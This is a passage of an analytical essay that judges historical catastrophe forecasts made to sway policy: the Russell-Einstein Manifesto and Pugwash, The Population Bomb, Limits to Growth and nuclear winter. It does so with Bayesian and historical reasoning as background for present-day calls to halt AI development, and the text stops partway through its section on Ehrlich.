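# Catastrophe forecasts made to change policy: how four of them aged, and what they suggest for calls to halt AI

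## How to judge a catastrophe forecast after the fact

A catastrophe forecast is a claim that some course of events will or may kill very large numbers of people or bring down a civilization. Scientists have made many such forecasts, often to get governments to act differently, and that purpose makes them hard to judge later. Unlike a meteorologist forecasting rain, a scientist who warns of a famine or a nuclear war is trying to change the chance that it happens. If the disaster never comes, its absence alone cannot show whether the scientist was wrong.

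Four forecasts of this kind are now old enough to check. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and nine others, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford entomologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted mass famine and demanded population control. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, used World3, a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution, to argue that growth would run into the planet's limits. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), by the astronomer Carl Sagan, warned of nuclear winter, in which fires lit by nuclear explosions send soot into the upper atmosphere and the Earth's surface cools severely.

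A fifth case is still open. Between 2023 and 2026 a number of researchers and company heads warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some campaigners use those warnings to argue for an AI halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of more capable AI systems. (A slowdown, or one company's pause, is a different and much smaller request.)

### What kind of claim was it?

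Whether a forecast failed depends on what its author committed to. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if something else happens, or if policy stays the same. Russell and Einstein reported the fear that "if many H-bombs are used there will be universal death". Nobody has since fought a war with many H-bombs, so the decades of survival after 1955 have not tested that sentence. The signatories also hedged it by writing that none of the experts would call the worst results certain, only possible. Events can hardly refute a claim that something is possible, which is a reason to look for other ways to test it.

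An unconditional forecast is a claim that something will happen whatever anyone does now. Ehrlich opened his book by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so readers could test the claim by waiting until 1980. He allowed that programs to raise food production could save many lives, but he thought that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

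A scenario is one run of a model, or one imagined sequence of events, under stated assumptions. Its author offers it as a possibility without predicting it. For one run in *The Limits to Growth*, for example, the team held the world's population constant after 1975 and kept the other assumptions of the model's standard run. Industrial output kept growing exponentially until the depletion of nonrenewable resources caused the industrial system to collapse suddenly. The team wanted to see whether a stable population would be enough to prevent collapse, and in the model it was not. Sagan and his co-workers likewise ran several dozen scenarios because no one knows how many warheads a nuclear war would involve.

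Authors can use the label "scenario" to avoid being judged on claims they did make. Ehrlich introduced three stories about the coming fifteen years as "just possibilities, not predictions", then added that they described the kinds of disasters that *will* occur. In the Los Angeles Times' *Futures Terrible and Terrific* in 1989, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth* denied that the book had contained any predictions, saying it had shown twelve possible futures. That is a fair defense of any single run, but the same author went on to restate the book's claim that endless expansion of the human economy is physically impossible, which is a claim about the world. In the book itself, Meadows and colleagues called their model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished" but said they did not expect further revisions to alter their broad conclusions much. A critic who treats each run as a failed prophecy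 misreads them, but critics are entitled to hold the team to those broad conclusions.

The specifics of a forecast are the parts that can be checked: dates, death tolls, places, thresholds and physical mechanisms. Russell and Einstein, for example, wrote that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb was now possible. Sagan gave a threshold. According to TIME's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, he estimated that the world could conceivably survive the detonation of at most 1,000 warheads, and he wanted the two superpowers to cut their combined arsenals below that number. Ehrlich's most famous specific was the date of the mass starvation, which he changed to "the 1970s and 1980s" in the revised edition (copyright 1971). A change like that is worth recording, because a forecast can't be checked if its author extends the deadline whenever it comes near.

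### The self-defeating prophecy

Forecasts about human affairs are harder to judge because a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes, as the sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He told a parable about a solvent bank in 1932 that fails within a day or so because enough depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. The belief was false until the depositors acted on it. Merton contrasted this with predictions about nature, such as the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on what they predict.

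In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior so much that it fails to come true. It is now more often called a self-defeating prophecy. He called the type important but set it aside there, and referred readers to a 1936 article for a general statement. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe in order to change policy hopes the forecast will be self-defeating.

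Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst in the spring, the owners lower the water level, and the dam holds. The dam's survival alone doesn't show whether the engineer was right. The dam may have been sound and the engineer wrong. The warning may have been correct, and lowering the water saved a weak dam. Or the dam may have been weak and the owners did too little to matter, but by luck the rains were light.

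Merton observed that a self-fulfilling prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the beginning. Similarly, a forecaster whose predicted catastrophe never happened may be tempted to cite its absence as proof that the warning worked. Sometimes the warning did work, but showing this requires evidence that specific people took specific actions because of it and that those actions could have prevented the disaster. Some forecasters ruled out this defense in advance. Ehrlich wrote in his prologue that no crash program could prevent the famines, so if crash programs did prevent them, he was wrong.

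Merton's comet example also applies to conditional forecasts. "If there is a nuclear war, soot will cool the planet" has a human part and a natural part. Leaders who hear the warning may avoid the war, but they cannot change how soot absorbs sunlight. The warning therefore cannot make the natural part false, and scientists can keep testing that part with fire data and climate models even if the war never comes. Such testing has limits, as Sagan conceded, because nobody can verify the long-term consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". He also held that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims about smaller matters, and it is sensible to judge his own predictions by that rule.

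### How much should survival change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a rough estimate of how much the absence of a catastrophe should count against a warning. In this invented example, an observer starts with a 50% belief that a warning is right. If it is right, the catastrophe has a 60% chance of happening when nobody acts and a 10% chance when people do. If the warning is wrong, the chance is zero either way. The period the warning covers then passes without a catastrophe.

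The rule takes the probability that the warning was right *and* nothing happened, and divides it by the total probability that nothing happened:

- If nobody acted: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%.
- If people acted: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%.

So a quiet outcome counts heavily against an ignored warning but hardly at all against a heeded one. After three such quiet periods in a row, each with the same fresh risk, belief in the ignored warning drops to about 6%, while belief in the heeded one is still about 42%. This reasoning is correct on these assumptions, but it should make people uneasy, because a warning that always provokes action can stay credible for a very long time without ever being right.

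The 47% includes cases in which the warning was right but no catastrophe would have happened anyway, so the chance that the warning saved anyone is lower. Suppose 100 warnings like this one are all heeded. Fifty are wrong, and nothing happens. Of the fifty that are right, five end in catastrophe despite the action. Another twenty would have ended quietly without any action, since a correct warning still carries a 40% chance of escape. In the remaining twenty-five, the action prevented a catastrophe (assuming that action never causes a catastrophe of its own). Among the ninety-five quiet outcomes, the warning was therefore wrong in 53%, right and acted on successfully in 26%, and right but followed by an escape that needed no action in 21%.

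In real history, it is often unclear whether anyone's actions made a difference. Someone who gives even odds that they did, and sees no link between that and whether the warning was true, should put the chance that it was true at about 39%. Most disagreement about old forecasts is over cases like this. Finding out what governments did, and why, might settle it, but more argument about the forecaster's character will not.

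### What to ask, and what counts as evidence

Anyone looking back at a catastrophe forecast can ask whether it changed a decision, whether its specifics proved correct, and what happened to the credibility of the people who made it.

The question about decisions is the hardest of the three because the answer depends on what would have happened without the forecast. A forecast had a policy effect if a decision would have been different, or later, without it. Historians have three kinds of evidence for this. The strongest is documents from the time, such as minutes, memoranda, letters and diaries, in which the people deciding give the forecast as a reason, though officials sometimes cite a respectable reason for something they meant to do anyway. Participants' later testimony is weaker because people misremember, and both the scientist who warned and the politician who acted have an interest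 in a story where the warning was wise and the politician listened. Timing is the weakest because it shows only that the forecast could have been a cause of the treaty or program that followed, and in most of these cases many other pressures favored the same decision.

The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto is a small example. *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, published by Pugwash, the organization of scientists that grew out of the manifesto, states that the text "led directly" to a conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Pugwash is describing its own origins, but the claim is well supported because the manifesto itself opens by calling on scientists to assemble in conference, and the timing fits. The claim covers only a meeting of scientists, and showing that any government changed course would require separate proof.

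A forecast can become famous without changing policy much. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) concludes that the consequences of nuclear use remained only incidental to nuclear policy in the forty years after the nuclear winter findings. The paper comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organization that works to reduce nuclear risks. If its conclusion is right, the nuclear winter forecast had little effect on policy, but that doesn't show whether the climate science was sound.

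A forecast can also lose credibility over a claim it never made. People have dismissed *The limits to growth* for wrongly predicting that oil would run out in 2000. A French commentary takes up this frequent complaint and answers that the report contains no such prediction. Anyone judging who deserved to lose credibility first has to check the specifics against the original text.

A forecast's accuracy, influence and benefit are separate. People may ignore an accurate forecast or act in large numbers on a false one, as the depositors did in Merton's parable when they believed the rumor and ruined a solvent bank. Ehrlich came close to denying that this separation matters. In a last chapter on what would follow if he was wrong, he proposed a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because the believer loses nothing if God does not exist. He argued that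 by acting on his forecast, readers would save the world if it was right and still leave people "better fed, better housed, and happier" if it was wrong.

The wager works only if the precaution does no harm when the danger turns out to be unreal. Ehrlich's prologue called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", a heavy burden to impose on people to prevent a famine that might not come. Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* ranks his book among the most influential of the twentieth century and holds that its predictions triggered a wave of repression around the world.

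## 1955: the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the Pugwash conferences

The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but the test that alarmed the public was Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. According to the Pacific Media Centre, the explosion had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times the most its designers had predicted. Fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air, landed on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles downwind. It also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the 23 men aboard died.

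The fallout contradicted what scientists outside the weapons laboratories had heard about the new bomb. An atomic bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima splits heavy nuclei (fission), which leaves radioactive fragments. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei join (fusion), which leaves few such fragments. People therefore took Bravo for a "clean" bomb, with a thousand times the blast and heat of an atomic bomb but no more radioactivity. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in London who had quit the wartime bomb project and taken up medical physics, relied on this account when he explained the bomb on the BBC's Panorama programme in April 1954. He first met Bertrand Russell, another guest, on the programme.

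Later that year Rotblat changed his mind. At a meeting in Liège he spoke with Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese physicist who had measured radioactivity in the Lucky Dragon's catch and then on the boat itself. Nishiwaki's figures were far too high for a clean bomb. Rotblat reasoned that there must be a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion reaction split more uranium, increasing the blast and raising the radioactivity nearly a thousandfold. Pugwash's *Revisiting the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (2014), a talk by the organization's then director, recounts that Sir John Cockcroft of the UK Atomic Energy Authority persuaded Rotblat not to publish, for fear that the Americans would think he had used secrets. Then, in February 1955, the US Atomic Energy Commission issued a report that Rotblat considered misleading, and he published. In an interview in the National Security Archive's collection,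 he remembered the commission telling people that fallout gave them no more radiation than a chest X-ray, a dose he knew.

Others soon supported Rotblat. In May, Cockcroft wrote in *Radiological Hazards* (1955) that a hydrogen bomb makes 100 to 1,000 times more radioactive products than an atom bomb, close to the result he had asked Rotblat to hold back. In August, *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the Soviet scientist Emanuel (1955), inferred the same three-stage design from fallout data. So the manifesto's main technical premise, that hydrogen bombs spread far more radioactivity than people had supposed, was correct.

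Russell's radio talk *Man's Peril*, broadcast on 23 December 1954, drew six to seven million listeners. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* points out that he had defended Western policy in the Cold War in the late 1940s, so it was hard to dismiss him as a Soviet mouthpiece. In February 1955 he proposed to Einstein that eminent scientists should do "something dramatic". Einstein signed Russell's draft on 11 April, a week before he died. Russell learned of the death on a flight to Paris and thought the plan was finished, until he found Einstein's letter at his hotel.

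The other signatories were Max Born of West Germany, Percy Bridgman, Hermann Muller and Linus Pauling of the United States, Frédéric Joliot-Curie of France, Leopold Infeld of Poland, Cecil Powell and Rotblat of Britain, and Hideki Yukawa of Japan. Nine of the eleven held Nobel Prizes. Russell wanted a politically balanced list, so that neither side could dismiss the statement as the other's propaganda, but he only partly succeeded. Joliot-Curie was openly communist and Infeld came from the Eastern bloc. But the historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb* (History News Network) that scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign. Many others have since used Russell's format of a short warning above a list of famous names, including AI researchers in 2023.

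### What the signatories claimed

Russell read the statement to the press at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. Its claims have not all aged equally well.

A later test supported the manifesto's figure of 2,500 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Hiroshima bomb is usually estimated to have had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, so a bomb 2,500 times as powerful would equal about 37 million tons, more than twice the size of Bravo. Nobody had exploded a bomb that large by 1955, but in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded one of about 50 million tons.

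Russell and Einstein were less consistent about fallout. They explained that a bomb exploding near the ground or under water sends radioactive particles into the upper air, which gradually fall as deadly dust or rain. They admitted that no one knew how widely the particles might spread, yet in the same sentence they reported that the best authorities were unanimous that a war with H-bombs might end the human race. If no one knew how far lethal fallout would spread, the experts can only have agreed that they could not rule out human extinction. Russell and Einstein added that the men who knew most were the gloomiest, but they did not name these men or explain how they had learned their views.

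Russell had become more careful over the years. RUSI's *Introducing the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in the Modern World* records that in 1946, when only atomic bombs existed, he told a London audience that war now meant "sooner or later, universal death". At the end of *Man's Peril* he told listeners that if they could not forget their quarrels, nothing lay ahead but universal death. The manifesto ends in nearly the same words, but with "the risk of universal death". Ten other people were going to sign it, which may explain the change.

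The manifesto's political claims are bolder than its claims about physics, which avoid certainty. Many people hoped to ban the new weapons without abolishing war, and the signatories called this hope illusory. They argued that once war broke out, both sides would start making H-bombs whatever they had promised, because a side that did not would lose. They would welcome an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, since it would reduce tension and the fear of surprise attack, but only as a first step. They asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They wrote in their draft resolution that nuclear weapons "will certainly be employed" in any future world war. Their only support for this certainty was the argument about incentives.

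Some of the eleven signatories objected to the wording. Joliot-Curie wanted to limit the renunciation of war to war "as a means of settling differences between States", so that it would not cover revolutions and civil wars. Muller insisted that any reduction of armaments be balanced and cover all kinds of arms.

The forecast that a world war would be nuclear is conditional, like the one about universal death, and neither has a date. The manifesto came closest to a claim that time could test in its call to choose between ending the human race and renouncing war. Seventy years later, people have done neither. Surviving this long does not rule out a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, since the chance of getting through seventy years at that rate would be 0.99 to the power of 70, or about 49%. The stark choice was still misleading, because it left out the outcome that followed, in which the great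 powers kept their nuclear weapons and went on fighting smaller wars without using them.

The signatories did not ask for an end to nuclear testing. The manifesto mentions the Bikini test only as evidence of how far fallout can spread. Some later readers have thought otherwise, including the historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), who summarize it in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* as a call to end the arms race and stop the tests. The distinction matters for judging the manifesto's influence, because the achievement people most often credit to it and its offshoots is a treaty on nuclear testing.

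### Could fallout kill everyone?

The danger from fallout depends largely on how soon it lands. Radiation from fresh fission products falls to roughly a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the level after one hour is 1,000 units, it is about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Coarse particles that come down within the first day are therefore extremely dangerous, as they were for the crew of the Lucky Dragon. A large bomb also carries fine particles into the upper atmosphere, where they can circle the globe, but these may take months or years to come down, and by then most of their radioactivity has gone. Longer-lived substances such as cesium-137 remain and can cause cancers over decades, which is a serious harm but very different from the death of whole populations.

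The nuclear powers unintentionally provided a partial check on this by testing their weapons in the atmosphere. The Castle tests of 1954 alone released about 2.5 times as much cesium-137 as the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, according to testimony that Pugwash cites. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* notes that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing in the atmosphere until 1963, France until 1974 and China until 1980. There were hundreds of explosions, including many hydrogen bombs, and nothing like universal death followed. The comparison is limited because governments spread the tests over decades and chose mostly remote sites, while in a war thousands of bombs might go off within days, many of them at ground level near cities.

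Fallout from a large nuclear war could therefore kill enormous numbers of people in the target countries and downwind of them, but fallout alone looks very unlikely to kill everyone. The signatories were right about the mechanism but, as far as anyone can now tell, wrong to fear that it would kill the whole species. Their error was smaller than the phrase "universal death" suggests, because they presented extinction as a possibility and admitted that they did not know how far the dust would travel.

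Even the manifesto's present-day admirers now largely emphasize dangers other than lethal dust. In July 2025 Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, called the manifesto "alarmingly relevant". He cited modeling in which an attack on American missile silos spreads fallout over most of the continental United States. For the rest of the world, he cited effects on the climate and a study predicting that even a limited war between India and Pakistan could cut China's farm output by up to 21% over four years. The manifesto did not mention any effect on climate. If a nuclear war could endanger people on every continent, it would more plausibly do so through famine than through the radioactive dust the manifesto described.

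### A private channel between the blocs

Earlier appeals by nuclear scientists had mostly failed. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk, James Franck and his colleagues in Chicago could not dissuade the Truman administration from using the atomic bomb, and an ambitious American plan for controlling atomic energy collapsed soon after the war. The signatories of 1955 had one advantage, because part of their request, that scientists meet, did not depend on governments.

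Even convening the conference took two years. A Soviet delegation attended a preliminary gathering in London in August 1955. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host the full conference in Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising ended that plan, as The Caravan recounts. The businessman Cyrus Eaton then paid for 22 scientists to meet at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. McMaster University counts seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and one Chinese scientist among them (Kraft and Sachse count four from the Soviet Union). The scientists divided into groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists, and chose a committee to organize further meetings.

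The organizers designed the later conferences to be private. Participants came by invitation and spoke for themselves, not for their governments, and nobody could later attribute a remark to the speaker. The committee set aside small rooms for private talks and filled the evenings with concerts, picnics and cocktail parties. Diplomats now call such unofficial contact Track II diplomacy. Scientists from the two blocs were supposed to put their national loyalties aside during meetings. Kraft and Sachse call this ideal an indispensable myth, because it gave people a reason to come and to keep coming when relations between the blocs were bad.

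The two sides also differed in whom they could reach. Western organizers such as Rotblat could criticize their governments but had little access to them. Soviet participants such as Aleksandr Topchiev could not dissent in public, and their authorities briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards, but they had direct links to the Kremlin. Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main study of Pugwash in the Soviet Union, called this the "paradox of state strength": an idea could reach the top more easily in a dictatorship if the right person carried it. Private talks between scientists could therefore affect a treaty through Soviet participants, who could take ideas from the meetings directly to their leaders.

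It also made the conferences suspect in the West. In 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis of them, which an H-Diplo review cites. But Western governments were by then beginning to see a use for the meetings, especially after one in Moscow in 1960, and started to send their own people. Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner came from the United States, and Solly Zuckerman and Cockcroft, who had once asked Rotblat to keep quiet, came from Britain.

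### Who should get the credit for the test ban?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. McMaster University credits Pugwash with a crucial role in negotiating it. A writer at Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, thought a literature review his organization had commissioned made "a fairly strong case" that the conferences had influenced national and international politics, especially this treaty.

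Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, makes the most specific claim. He writes that at a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed seismic stations that would record tremors automatically. Western governments wanted inspectors on Soviet soil because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake from a distance, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. Tamper-proof boxes might have satisfied both sides.

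But black boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the three governments left out of the ban in order to reach agreement. They needed no stations on each other's territory to detect tests in the air, which leave traces that other countries can pick up. Rotblat had worked out the design of Bravo from dust on a fishing boat, and governments had nine years after that to improve their instruments. Street may still be right in a weaker sense, if the 1962 talks kept negotiators interested or helped them trust one another, but he offers no document to show that they did.

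In the National Security Archive interview, Rotblat himself emphasized fallout. He said that after he published his analysis, people began to worry, mass movements formed against atmospheric tests, and the American and British governments eventually decided that the tests were dangerous. By this account, the credit belongs to his 1955 article and the protesters, and hardly at all to the conferences. But Rotblat was a participant with a stake in the story, and his memory for detail was imperfect. He remembered Bravo as a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times its real size.

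Wittner, who has written a three-volume history of the antinuclear movement, largely agrees about how the manifesto influenced policy. He thinks Rotblat and Pugwash laid the groundwork for the treaty, but that the manifesto affected policymakers mostly indirectly, through public opposition. That opposition led Eisenhower to agree, reluctantly, to a moratorium on tests in 1958, and it later pushed Kennedy away from atmospheric testing. Kennedy chose Norman Cousins, a founder of the protest group SANE, as his test-ban emissary to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The signatories contributed to these protests. Russell became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in 1957 Pauling started an appeal against testing that some 11,000 scientists signed within months. People also had reasons to protest that had nothing to do with Russell, beginning with the Lucky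 Dragon.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war, and Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the treaty as "hastily arranged" in its aftermath. Governments had been holding disarmament talks since 1955 and Pugwash scientists had been meeting since 1957, but the three powers did not sign until about ten months after the crisis. This timing suggests, though only weakly, that the crisis did more than the conferences to bring about the treaty. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev for most of those ten months, which suggests that the leaders wanted unofficial channels and had others besides Pugwash.

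Historians of Pugwash are more cautious about its influence than its members are. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) concludes that Pugwash "arguably" influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and "may have" influenced policy directly. The evidence is poor partly because the organizers preferred to talk and were wary of putting anything sensitive on paper. Many of the relevant government files are also still secret, and Pugwash has no institutional archive, according to the abstract of *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), a historian's survey of the field. Kraft and Sachse suggest taking the long life of Pugwash as a sign of its usefulness. Its survival does show that people kept finding the meetings worth attending, but not that the meetings changed any treaty.

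Pugwash probably helped a little to bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, by giving scientists who advised the two sides practice in discussing verification together. Fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis mattered more, and neither depended on the conferences. Without Pugwash, the two sides would probably still have signed much the same treaty.

### The later treaties and Gorbachev

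The case for influence is stronger with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. A country that fears its missiles will no longer get through a rival's defenses builds more of them, and it may worry that the rival now feels safe enough to strike first. Soviet scientists, who had access to their leaders, heard such arguments for limiting defenses from Western colleagues. Kraft and colleagues report that Evangelista highlights the role of Pugwash in preparing both this treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

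The strong claim is doubtful here too. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study posted on a forum about effective philanthropy, is sympathetic to the idea that the talks mattered. In the discussion below it, the study's author suggests that any effect the talks had was to make the Soviet side keener on extensive limits, but does not think they were necessary for the outcome. Both governments also had an obvious interest in avoiding the cost of a missile defense race.

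Pugwash's known contribution to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is smaller. Street reports that a working group at the 1967 Pugwash conference reviewed the drafts that the superpowers had submitted in Geneva and proposed ways to make them more acceptable to other states. He does not identify any wording that governments took from the group. According to RUSI, Rotblat considered the treaty the most significant result to which the manifesto had contributed. But the superpowers had already written their drafts, so the working group could at most have improved an existing text.

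The best evidence that the manifesto itself influenced anyone in power comes from thirty years after its publication. The signatories had written that people must "learn to think in a new way", and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made "new thinking" the slogan of his foreign policy. Wittner believes that he took the idea from the manifesto. Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later praised the text for giving politicians the key to the hardest problems of the age, and Gorbachev's adviser Georgi Arbatov traced major ideas of the new thinking to Einstein and Russell. Their testimony is more convincing than claims by the people who issued the warning, because they were among those who received it. But they also had a motive to credit the manifesto, since reformers would rather cite Einstein than admit that their country could no longer afford the arms race. The manifesto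 may have given Gorbachev language for a policy that he had other reasons to adopt.

### What failed, and what became of the text

The signatories' central request was that governments renounce war, and none did. The nuclear powers kept building warheads until the world's stockpiles passed 65,000 at the height of the Cold War. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from three in 1955 to nine now. Even the test ban changed less than its name suggests, because the superpowers kept testing underground and France and China stayed out of the treaty.

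None of this did much damage to the signatories' reputation. They had set no date for the catastrophe, so they never had to explain why it hadn't arrived on time, and the fear of extinction by fallout faded without any public review of whether it had been justified. The attacks on them were mostly political. Rotblat recalled that members of the House of Lords had attacked him viciously over his article, and Western critics accused Pugwash of serving Soviet interests. In 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts against nuclear arms.

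Pugwash's *70th Anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* reports that 150 scientists, politicians and members of the public met at the Royal Society in London on 8 July 2025 to mark the anniversary, and that the event included a reading of the manifesto. Pugwash's president, Hussain Al-Shahristani, repeated the resolution's phrase that nuclear weapons "threaten the continued existence of mankind". The British politician Lord Browne credited scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain with laying the foundations of arms control and making it possible to "trust but verify". A panel then discussed great-power rivalry, the danger of a new arms race, and how to revive arms control and reduce nuclear risks. The 1955 signatories had called a complete ban on nuclear weapons only a first step.

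## 1968: what The Population Bomb predicted and what happened

Unlike Russell and Einstein, Paul Ehrlich said when his catastrophe would come. Ehrlich, who studied butterflies, wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne, a conservation biologist, although only his name appeared on the cover. Ballantine Books published it as a 95-cent paperback in May 1968. Smithsonian magazine reports that people ignored it at first, but a historian writing in The Conversation puts its eventual sales at more than two million copies. On 9 February 1970, according to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026), Johnny Carson gave Ehrlich a full hour of *The Tonight Show*, and Ehrlich returned more than 20 times.

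Ehrlich added a deadline to a fear that was much older than his book. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow the food supply, and two bestsellers of 1948 revived the argument, as Kovarik (2026) points out in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*. The Hugh Moore Fund had already used the book's title on a pamphlet in 1954, and distributed some two million copies over the years.

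### Why he thought famine was certain

Ehrlich built his argument on doubling time, the number of years a population takes to become twice as large. If 30 people are born and 10 die each year for every thousand inhabitants, the population grows by 20 per thousand, or 2%. Adding a flat 20 people a year would take 50 years to produce a second thousand. But the newcomers have children too, so the growth compounds and the doubling takes only about 35 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a close estimate.)

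By Ehrlich's figures, the human population once took about a thousand years to double. The doubling that ended around 1850 took 200 years, the next took 80, and at 1968 growth rates another would take 37. The populations of many poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads, electricity and doctors in the same time to keep living standards from falling.

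Ehrlich argued that Western medicine had cut deaths in poor countries without cutting births. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, began using DDT against malaria mosquitoes in 1946, and its death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954 and later to 8. About 40% of the people in poor countries were under 15, so the number of parents was bound to rise for years. Since no population can grow forever, either births would have to fall or deaths would have to rise again. He thought births could no longer fall in time.

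Ehrlich's evidence on food relied heavily on two bad years. Food production in poor countries had kept pace with population until about 1958 and then started to slip. Crop failures in 1965 and 1966 wiped out a decade of gains, and in 1966 the United States shipped nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of its crop, to India. The 1967 harvest was good almost everywhere. Ehrlich attributed this recovery largely to the weather. He acknowledged that India's monsoons had been bad before then, but he still treated the earlier failures as the start of the crisis. Interpreting good and bad years so differently would make almost any series of harvests look like a crisis.

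He considered the possible solutions and rejected them. Most unfarmed land was too dry or too poor, and at one Brazilian settlement in the Amazon the cleared soil had hardened into something like rock in less than five years. Nobody knew how to farm the open sea. Even on optimistic forecasts, desalination plants would supply the whole world with 20 billion gallons of water a day by 1984, when the United States alone would need 600 billion. Incaparina, a protein-rich food made from corn and cottonseed, had been on sale in Central America for more than a decade with little effect. The big American grain surpluses were gone. Even drastic population control would take decades to work.

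Much of this was sensible. Ehrlich was right that neither desalinated water nor protein powder would feed the world, but he was wrong about seeds.

### What he committed himself to

In his prologue, Ehrlich predicted unconditionally that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s and that the world death rate would rise substantially whatever anyone did. He was less definite in the chapter on food, where he admitted that the scale of the famines was hard to guess. If the optimists were right, he wrote, the existing level of misery might continue for two decades. The pessimists, whom he found more convincing, expected massive famines by the early 1980s at the latest. When he changed the prologue's date to "the 1970s and 1980s" in the revised edition, he brought it closer to what he had already written in the food chapter.

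The revision also made Ehrlich's figures more consistent. In 1968 he had put deaths from starvation at 3.5 million or more that year. In the revised edition he wrote that at least ten million people would starve in each year of the 1970s. At that minimum rate, it would take two decades to reach 200 million, which is barely enough to justify "hundreds of millions"; the total after one decade would be only 100 million.

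The book includes three stories that Ehrlich labeled as possibilities. In one, a war in Thailand leads to a Chinese nuclear attack whose fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a general nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he called cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, and as many as half a billion people starve before a recovery begins. Because he presented these as possibilities, critics can't fairly count the wars as failed predictions. But mass famine occurs in all three stories, even though the politics differ, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

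Ehrlich's most quoted prediction about India, that it could not feed 200 million more people by 1980, came from another expert, Raymond Ewell. Vox attributes it to Ehrlich, as does Bauch in *The Bomb That Never Went Off*, but in the book Ehrlich is quoting Ewell, who thought that India might manage it by 1990 or 2000. Ehrlich still shares the blame for the forecast, because he quoted it with approval and added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". Bauch writes that India reached self-sufficiency some time in the 1970s and had added roughly 160 million people by 1980.

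Statements about the end of England and mass deaths in the United States also circulate under Ehrlich's name, but usually without the speech or article they came from, so it is safer not to count them. His 1974 book, *The End of Affluence*, is easier to judge. In the passage that Bauch quotes, Ehrlich raised only the possibility that a billion or more people *could* starve. He also made a dated claim, which later became relevant to a bet, that mankind *would* enter an age of scarcity before 1985, with accessible supplies of many key minerals nearly exhausted.

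### What happened to food and deaths

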